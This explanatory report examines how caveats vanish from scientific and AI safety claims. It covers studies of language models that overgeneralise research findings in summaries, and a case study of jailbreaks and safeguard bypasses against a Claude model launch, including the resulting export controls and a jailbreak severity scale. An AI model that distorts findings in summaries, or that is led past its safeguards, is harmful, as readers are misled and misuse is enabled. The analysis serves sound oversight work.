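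Still, reporters left out the explicit statement in four stories out of five. They kept cautious wording more often when it was in the claim itself. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. This is a good reason to build the limit into the claim instead of adding a separate sentence lower down. Press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared that a caveat was present, but not necessarily where it was. Yet journalists have often pointed out that few people read to the end.

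Press offices can change their habits. In the trial, more than 30% of draft releases on observational studies already had a caveat about cause and effect, up from under 10% in 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also found less overstatement after the 2014 study, though the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the drop.

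All this evidence comes from health news, much of it British. An AI company has a stronger commercial motive to exaggerate than a university does, and people share its launch posts without waiting for a reporter. Cautious wording may help less in AI companies' announcements, particularly if the company didn't want it.

### What language models do to a scientific claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They called a conclusion broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving quantities, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two particular doses of a drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's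 summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". A chatbot could similarly turn "twelve testers found no universal jailbreak" into "the safeguard resists jailbreaks".

The table covers 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with.

| Model | Broad summaries, plain request | Broad summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
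| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76%. Temperature controls how random the output is, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

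Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew broad conclusions in 40 of its summaries of 100 abstracts, twice as many as the abstracts themselves did. ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count among the models that overgeneralise, did so in only one more. The two results fell narrowly on either side of the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064 for Claude and p = 0.047 for ChatGPT).

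The researchers also had three models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been broad, for instance, odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 68% for the models, a little over twice the share.

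The evidence sometimes supports a broad conclusion. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a company's marketing staff might do worse. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. But the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, so we can't assume the problem has gone away.

### METR's time horizons

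METR's chart of AI time horizons shows how a result can lose its caveats even when its authors explain it carefully. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure matters for safety because METR uses it to judge whether models could pose certain risks, as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

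METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other number, b, sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. It succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and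 three hours, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Many people read far more into the chart. Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the original paper did not claim to cover tasks in general, but social media posts did. METR (2026) published a clarification in January by one of the paper's main authors, who thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20. The author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

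He also rejected several misreadings. A horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to the model, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. But he stood by the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. It was much more reliable than any single estimate because the horizons in the data ranged over several orders of magnitude.

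### When the alarming version spreads

A month later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. The story mentions software when it introduces the chart, but its sentence about the trend leaves out both software and the success rate. It also treats doubling the task length as doubling the AI's ability.

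*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows why that last step is wrong. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

The headline also used a caveat to make the result more alarming. METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, which made its estimates less precise. That is a reason to trust the latest figure less, but the headline presented it as further evidence of fast progress. This is partly right, because the models outgrew the tasks by improving. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, accounts for both points. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take its 12-hour estimate for Claude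 Opus 4.6 literally, since the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but still concluded that her own forecasts had been too low.

Caveats on findings about dangerous abilities are lost as easily as caveats on findings about safety, since "AI is getting twice as good" makes a better story than a statement about software tasks. A safety team may be less inclined to correct an exaggerated warning than an exaggerated claim of safety, especially if it thinks the public is too relaxed. But if what the warning predicted doesn't happen, people may take the next one less seriously.

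METR now puts some of these limits where readers of the chart will see them. On its web page, it gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR has been open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but less open about how small and biased its sample was of the people whose times it used for comparison.

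Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included a caveat in the title of their November update to METR's measurements. After *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the title adds that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. They also tested work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Some coverage kept this limit in the headline. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models lag on judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, also included the failure on judgement, but left the 50% success rate out of both the headline and the opening paragraphs.

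Two articles are very little evidence, but a plausible explanation is that the weakness on judgement was a finding, with an example that a reporter could retell, while the 50% was part of a definition, which reporters tend to cut. An author can sometimes keep a caveat from being cut by testing it and reporting the result.

### Writing the press release

Suppose the developer of Alder 2, the invented model from earlier sections, wants to announce the model's hacking results. Alder 2 gained a foothold on nine of 24 simulated company networks but took over none.

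1. Put the main caveat in the headline and the first sentence. "Alder 2 passes hacking tests" leaves a reporter nothing to be careful about. "Alder 2 stalled after breaking into nine of 24 simulated company networks" is harder to distort, because nobody can report the stall without the break-ins. The first sentence should use the past tense and include numbers: "In August 2026 we gave Alder 2 ten attempts at each of 24 simulated company networks, and it got into nine but took control of none." Both people and chatbots can still broaden this, but they have to change more of it.

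2. Supply a limit that reporters can quote. In the study by Yavchitz and colleagues, 83% of the releases quoted an author or editor, and about half of those interviews played up the results. The developer could use the quotation for a caveat instead, from the person who ran the test: "We tested Alder 2 as a beginner might use it. We don't yet know what an experienced hacker could do with it." Adams and colleagues expect quoted caveats to survive better than the ones they tested, most of which were not in quotation marks.

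3. State the likeliest wrong reading and reject it. For Alder 2 there is one in each direction. "An experienced hacker might get much further than we did, so this test does not show that Alder 2 is useless to criminals. It did not break into any real companies either. All 24 networks were simulations, with nobody defending them." Each correction begins with a true statement or a denial, so an editor who cuts the second half doesn't leave a false claim behind. METR published its clarification ten months after the original paper, when the chart was already famous. The release should include the correction from the start.

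4. Brief reporters before publication. The person who writes the story often doesn't write the headline, so the developer should send a short, accurate headline that an editor can use. It should also send a chart with the main limit printed on it, the phone number of someone who ran the test, and the name of an outside expert who is free to criticise it. On the call, the developer can ask the reporter to explain the result back. The press release studies did not test briefings, so the case for this step is common sense.

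5. Have a person and a model summarise the draft. Someone outside the team should read it for one minute, put it away, and write down what they would tell a friend. Then the developer should ask several current chatbots to summarise it in one sentence, 20 times each, in fresh conversations. The request should be as plain as an ordinary reader's, with no instruction to be accurate. Even if a chatbot keeps the caveat all 20 times, it could still drop it in up to 14% of such summaries, by the zero-failure formula.

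If the caveat disappears from the summaries, the developer should rewrite the release, since it can't control how other people prompt their chatbots. For example, if "Alder 2 failed to hack any companies" keeps appearing in them, the developer could change the first sentence of the release to "Alder 2 failed to take control of the nine simulated company networks it broke into" and give the total of 24 in the second.

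## Worked example: the Claude Fable 5 launch and the government order that followed

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within three days Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both forms offline.

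Anthropic had published most of the caveats readers needed to understand these events. Few were still mentioned after the first week, and Anthropic itself dropped the most important one.

### The launch post, claim by claim

The table lists the main safety claims that Anthropic made in its launch post.

| Claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Nothing specific, because it names no harm, attacker or test | Whether the model is safe for any particular use |
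| An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | A safeguard that similar testers could break every hundred hours or so | Narrower jailbreaks, and universal ones that take longer to find |
| Other outside testers found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one | That any of these testers had completed one by launch day | Whether AISI would complete one with more time |
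| It is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely | Any reading of the post as a guarantee | How long one would take to find, and how soon Anthropic would notice |
| Classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks | That Fable 5 itself does these tasks for people who ask openly | What happens when someone tries to get round the classifiers |
| In a partner's test, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn hacking requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques | That those techniques easily work on single requests | Longer conversations, new techniques and attackers who adapt |

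The riskiest wording in the post was "safe for general use", which appeared in the opening sentence and presented Anthropic's decision to release the model as a property of the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* later described Fable as a model "which the company had said was safe". That is a fair summary of the opening sentence but not of the rest of the post. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* was more careful than Anthropic, reporting only that the company believed its guardrails made the model "safe enough for public release".

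Fable 5 made no progress on the hacking tasks in Anthropic's chart, which looks like a perfect score for its safeguards. Anthropic noted under the chart that nobody in these tests had tried to evade the safeguards, so the result only covers people who ask plainly for help with an attack. Anthropic had also set Fable 5 to block these requests outright in the test, whereas customers' requests go to Opus 4.8. According to the system card, Anthropic found that Fable 5 as customers use it therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, which is much better than no progress.

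A second chart did involve evasion. An automated attacker tried to get past the safeguards of several Claude models, and Fable 5 resisted better than its publicly available predecessors. Anthropic explained that most of the tasks were very simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. This caveat is useful because it shows the likely direction of the error. The chart probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a serious attack.

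Like any test that uses a fixed list of attacks, the partner's test of 30 public techniques doesn't show whether other attacks would work. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, ran its own catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on launch day. Eleven worked, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the partner tested only harmful hacking requests and 0DIN did not say what its eleven jailbreaks got the model to do.

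0DIN's counts suggest that Anthropic's safeguards are improving, but they can't show by how much. Hall calls eleven a minimum because testing was cut short when Anthropic suspended the model. Without knowing how much testing 0DIN had planned, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 91 reflects better safeguards. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a larger test, also found both progress and weaknesses. It used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks, but more succeeded than the averages suggest, mainly those that adapted to the model's answers.

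Anthropic's most useful statement in the launch post was its admission that complete prevention is probably impossible. It added that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. A successful attack would not necessarily disprove that claim, and outsiders could check it if Anthropic published how long each jailbreak took to find and how soon its staff noticed. But the warning was about universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not tell readers to expect a narrow one, which someone found within days.

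### How the UK caveat disappeared

Anthropic's sentence about AISI was accurate, but easy to shorten misleadingly. It gave the good news first and mentioned AISI's progress towards breaking the system only after a dash and the word "although", so anyone who stopped at the dash missed that progress. The sentence was also vague about how long AISI had worked and how far it had got. The progress mattered because AISI had eventually broken every system in its earlier tests. If it had got partway in a brief test, it might well have succeeded with more time.

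The system card has a section on AISI's attempts to break the safeguards, but in the executive summary Anthropic wrote only that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

None of four early news stories mentioned the progress. The Axios story gave no jailbreak results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* mentioned the 1,000 hours but not AISI. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5* reported that outside testers had "failed to uncover critical bypasses". Critical bypasses include far more than universal jailbreaks, so this wording made the result sound better than Anthropic had claimed.

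ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* also left out the progress, but this may not have been ITPro's choice. The article quoted Anthropic as saying that outside organisations "also failed to find universal jailbreaks", which does not match the wording of the launch post. Anthropic may have given reporters a shorter version without the caveat. If so, the omission began in the material the source supplied, which is where studies of health news find that much exaggeration begins.

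On 12 June, Anthropic left out AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company listed AISI among the testers who had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, then wrote that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak. That can be true even though AISI had made progress towards one. But by naming AISI without mentioning that progress, Anthropic invited readers to count AISI's test as a clean result. It was the worst time to leave this out, because the government and the public were arguing about how easily someone could break these safeguards.

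Reporters repeated the shorter version. Quartz named AISI among the testers, "none of which found a universal jailbreak". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reported no universal jailbreaks. It credited the 1,000 hours to internal and external testers combined, but that figure covered only the outside bounty.

Anthropic could have made the caveat harder to lose by putting it first:

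"In a brief first test, the UK AI Security Institute got partway to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Nobody has completed one yet, including the participants in a bug bounty that ran for over 1,000 hours."

The word "completed" helps because a reader who sees only the second sentence can tell from it that someone may have started. Ideally the first sentence would also give the length of the test and the share of tasks that AISI's method unlocked.

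### The first disputed break

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company argued that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

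The reply was more specific than those most developers give, but only Anthropic has the records needed to check which model answered. The company also said it had reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content. That is reassuring only if its monitoring would have caught such a case.

The reply also depended on a strict definition. Anthropic argued that a method counted as a true jailbreak only if it bypassed the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Under that definition, getting past a safeguard was not a jailbreak if the answer was harmless.

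### From Amazon's report to the export order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in launch week, found a way past its hacking safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials.

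Shortly after 5 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including many of its own staff. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

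Four days later, Hall blamed the order on Pliny's jailbreak. Most reporting attributed it to Amazon instead, and Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's report had prompted the order.

### The government's reasons

Officials had some good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class could cause serious damage without safeguards, and a credible company had got past those safeguards within two days of the launch. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, quotes a White House official as saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings. Officials felt they had "proof" and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but made no commitment.

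The two sides describe these talks differently. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given no details of the threat when it set the deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and pausing access. An administration official said the order covered only Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

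Amazon's report was probably not the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved it. Better wording in the launch post might therefore not have prevented the order.

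### Anthropic's objections and the outside experts

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also objected to the process, because the letter contained no details and the government had given it only verbal evidence. It wrote that no leading developer could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

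Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers made requests that software defenders make every day, and needed several manual steps to turn the answers into working tests. She considered this ordinary defensive work, "not a guardrail bypass", and argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

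Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while attackers kept using foreign models. The signatures are weaker evidence about the report itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, had at least spoken with technical staff involved, and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

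Other critics objected to how the government had acted. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems.

Much of this argument confused whether the safeguard failed with whether anyone gained a dangerous ability. Anthropic and Moussouris had a strong answer to the second question, since a method that reveals only what weaker models already reveal adds little danger. But that doesn't settle whether the safeguard failed. Fable 5 had initially refused to do the work, and the researchers then got it to help. An official who saw this could reasonably worry that a similar method would get it to help with something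 more dangerous. When the government issued the order, neither side had published evidence that ruled this out.

### The return of Fable 5

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

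This supports what Anthropic and Moussouris had said about the danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It also contradicts the claim that nobody had got past the safeguard.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model's answers would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one technique and gives no information about techniques invented later. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had tested or whether it had varied them. Even with no failures, it would take about 300 independent attempts to support "over 99%" with 95% confidence.

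Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without harming defenders, and she was about half right. Anthropic blocked the behaviour, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this side effect prominently, in the sentence right after it reported that government researchers had praised the safeguards. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

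Coverage of the models' return left out some of the limits on Anthropic's claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* correctly tied the 99% to Amazon's technique, but its subheading called the safeguards "US-Approved". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had independently verified the 99%. Anthropic had written only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment included no figure, and it reached the public through Anthropic.

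Anthropic's own wording had improved in places. It now described the safeguards as making Fable 5 "safer for general use", which prompts readers to ask what it is safer than. It also wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak "at the time of writing", so a later discovery would not make the sentence false. But in the same post, Anthropic claimed that because of its safeguards, Fable 5 provides no uniquely dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had just explained that the underlying model does have them. It would be more accurate to say that Fable 5 does not provide these abilities as long as the safeguards hold.

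### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also changed how it used the word "jailbreak". Earlier in June it had told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something dangerous. On 30 June it called any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards a jailbreak, and classed those reported so far for Fable 5 as "minor". They had worked only on requests in what it calls a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. The wider definition is better because it lets a developer admit that a safeguard failed without suggesting that serious harm followed.

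In July, with comments from its Glasswing partners, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such failures, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
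- Breadth is how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

They add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise that level, for instance if no quick fix is possible, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the technique is easy and well known.

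Suppose a researcher gets past the safeguards of a hypothetical model and makes it find one critical flaw in widely used payroll software. No other tool can find the flaw. The jailbreak took her four months to develop, works on the first try and can't be used to find any other flaw. She tells only the developer, but a few weeks later someone else posts the method online. A year later, every security scanner detects the flaw.

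| Axis | When she reports it | After the method is online | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0, because it works for one flaw | 0 | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0, because she keeps it secret | Maximum | Not needed |
| Result | A provisional level that assessors would probably raise, since the flaw is critical and the software widely used | A higher total | CJS-0 |

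The model's behaviour is the same in all three columns. A severity level therefore needs a date, like any other safety result, and someone has to rescore the jailbreak when circumstances change.

The scale separates two questions that people confused in June: whether a technique gets past a model's safeguards, and how much capability the user gains by doing so. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique had a capability gain of about zero, which would make it CJS-0. Neither "jailbroken" nor "not a jailbreak" conveys both answers. A reporter could have written, "Researchers got past Fable 5's hacking safeguards, but only to do things that weaker public models already do."

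Resilient Cyber objects that a score for the technique alone leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had this problem for years with CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies used CVSS to set repair deadlines until the government replaced it with a method that considers factors such as whether attackers are using a flaw.

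The author also doubts that AI companies should own the scale used to grade failures of their own products, and would prefer that an industry body own it, such as OWASP, which is developing a broader score for AI security flaws. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. The objection is still a good one, because Anthropic's main argument against the export order was that other models could do the same things, and its scale gives the lowest grade to any jailbreak whose results other models could also produce.

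The rule about capability gain has another weakness. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one model could score zero because attackers can already get that ability from the others. But together the companies would have made the ability much easier to obtain. The scale measures what one more jailbreak adds, but a regulator also needs to know how much danger already exists.

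### What happened afterwards

As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI's non-adaptive tests in July found none. The answers Cisco's researchers got from Claude that month are not evidence of a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic soon replaced the safeguards that most of the launch claims described. The bug bounty participants had attacked the hacking safeguards before the June repair. The new classifier blocks more, so it is probably no easier to break, but the earlier 1,000 hours of attacks don't count as testing of it.

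By contrast, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. At launch it had reported that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure did not show how much their effect varied between users. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model by about 85%. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would still generally catch harmful requests, but it did not report any attempts to jailbreak the filter. Anyone relying on a June result about biology would need to ask for a new one.

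Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its September release, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor AISI said their cooperation had ended. But if Anthropic says that no tester has found a universal jailbreak for a future model, readers should check whether AISI was among the testers.

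In June Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". In November Amodei said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause is a good reason not to extend the June judgement to Anthropic's next model, but it is not evidence that anyone has broken Fable 5's safeguards.

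## When regulators and buyers treat a passed evaluation as certification

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a stated standard. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, one news site called its safeguards "US-Approved", but neither lifting export controls nor praising a safeguard is certification.

### What certification requires

An ordinary lift certificate has five features that an AI evaluation usually lacks. The table compares the certificate with the evaluation of Alder 2, the fictional model that took over none of 24 simulated company networks.

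| Feature | Lift certificate | Alder 2's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Load and braking limits, set before the inspection | None, since the developer chose the networks and nobody set a passing score |
| Authorised assessor | An inspector whom the authorities recognise | The developer's own engineers |
| Defined scope | One lift, up to a stated load | The August 2026 version, an unskilled attacker, undefended networks |
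| Surveillance | Repeat inspections | Monthly checks by the developer's head of security |
| Revocation | The inspector can have the lift taken out of service | The developer can withdraw its claim, but nobody can make it do so |

An author can supply the scope by writing carefully, but the other four depend on institutions, so a good description alone can't turn an evaluation into a certificate.

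A fixed standard is hard to write for AI. The results of red-teaming and uplift studies vary with the testers, and CSET notes that even their mood can matter. Developers can also train towards a fixed standard. Corporate Compliance Insights cites a NIST draft that warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. One defence is to keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers cannot see. It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it won't yet help certify chatbots.

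NIST is also helping organisations write their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A hospital would learn more from such a test than from a general benchmark. But if every buyer writes its own test, a pass at one hospital can't be compared with a pass at another, and can't be the basis for a certificate.

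The standard also has to measure the right thing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, whereas aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets that depend on how bad a failure would be. Two AI agents can both succeed 90% of the time, but an owner can keep an agent away from the tasks it fails on only if they are the same tasks each time.

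The researchers ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They used only a few benchmarks and call the findings preliminary, but the results are still a good reason not to accept an accuracy score as a certificate of reliability. They add that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but not for one that works alone. A certificate would therefore have to specify how the agent will be supervised.

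### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to certification. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. These cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The provider must check its system against the requirements in a "conformity assessment", then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and machinery.

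Most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems assess their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, whose text predates the July 2026 amendments, only biometric systems in this group may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Even a biometrics provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write to support EU law. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for those products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other high-risk systems, but it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

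Buyers can often tell from the CE mark which kind of assessment took place. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires a notified body's identification number to follow the mark if that body was responsible for the assessment. The number must also appear in any advertising that mentions the mark.

| What a buyer sees | What it means | What the buyer might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| CE mark without a number | The provider declares that the system meets the requirements | Someone outside the company tested it |
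| CE mark with a number | A notified body assessed it | The body spent weeks trying to break it |
| A notified body's certificate | The system met the requirements at the time of assessment | Every later version does too |
| "Follows a harmonised standard" | The law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers | The standard covers every risk |
| "Signed the Code of Practice" | The developer has volunteered to follow a code for general-purpose models | The EU has tested or approved the model |

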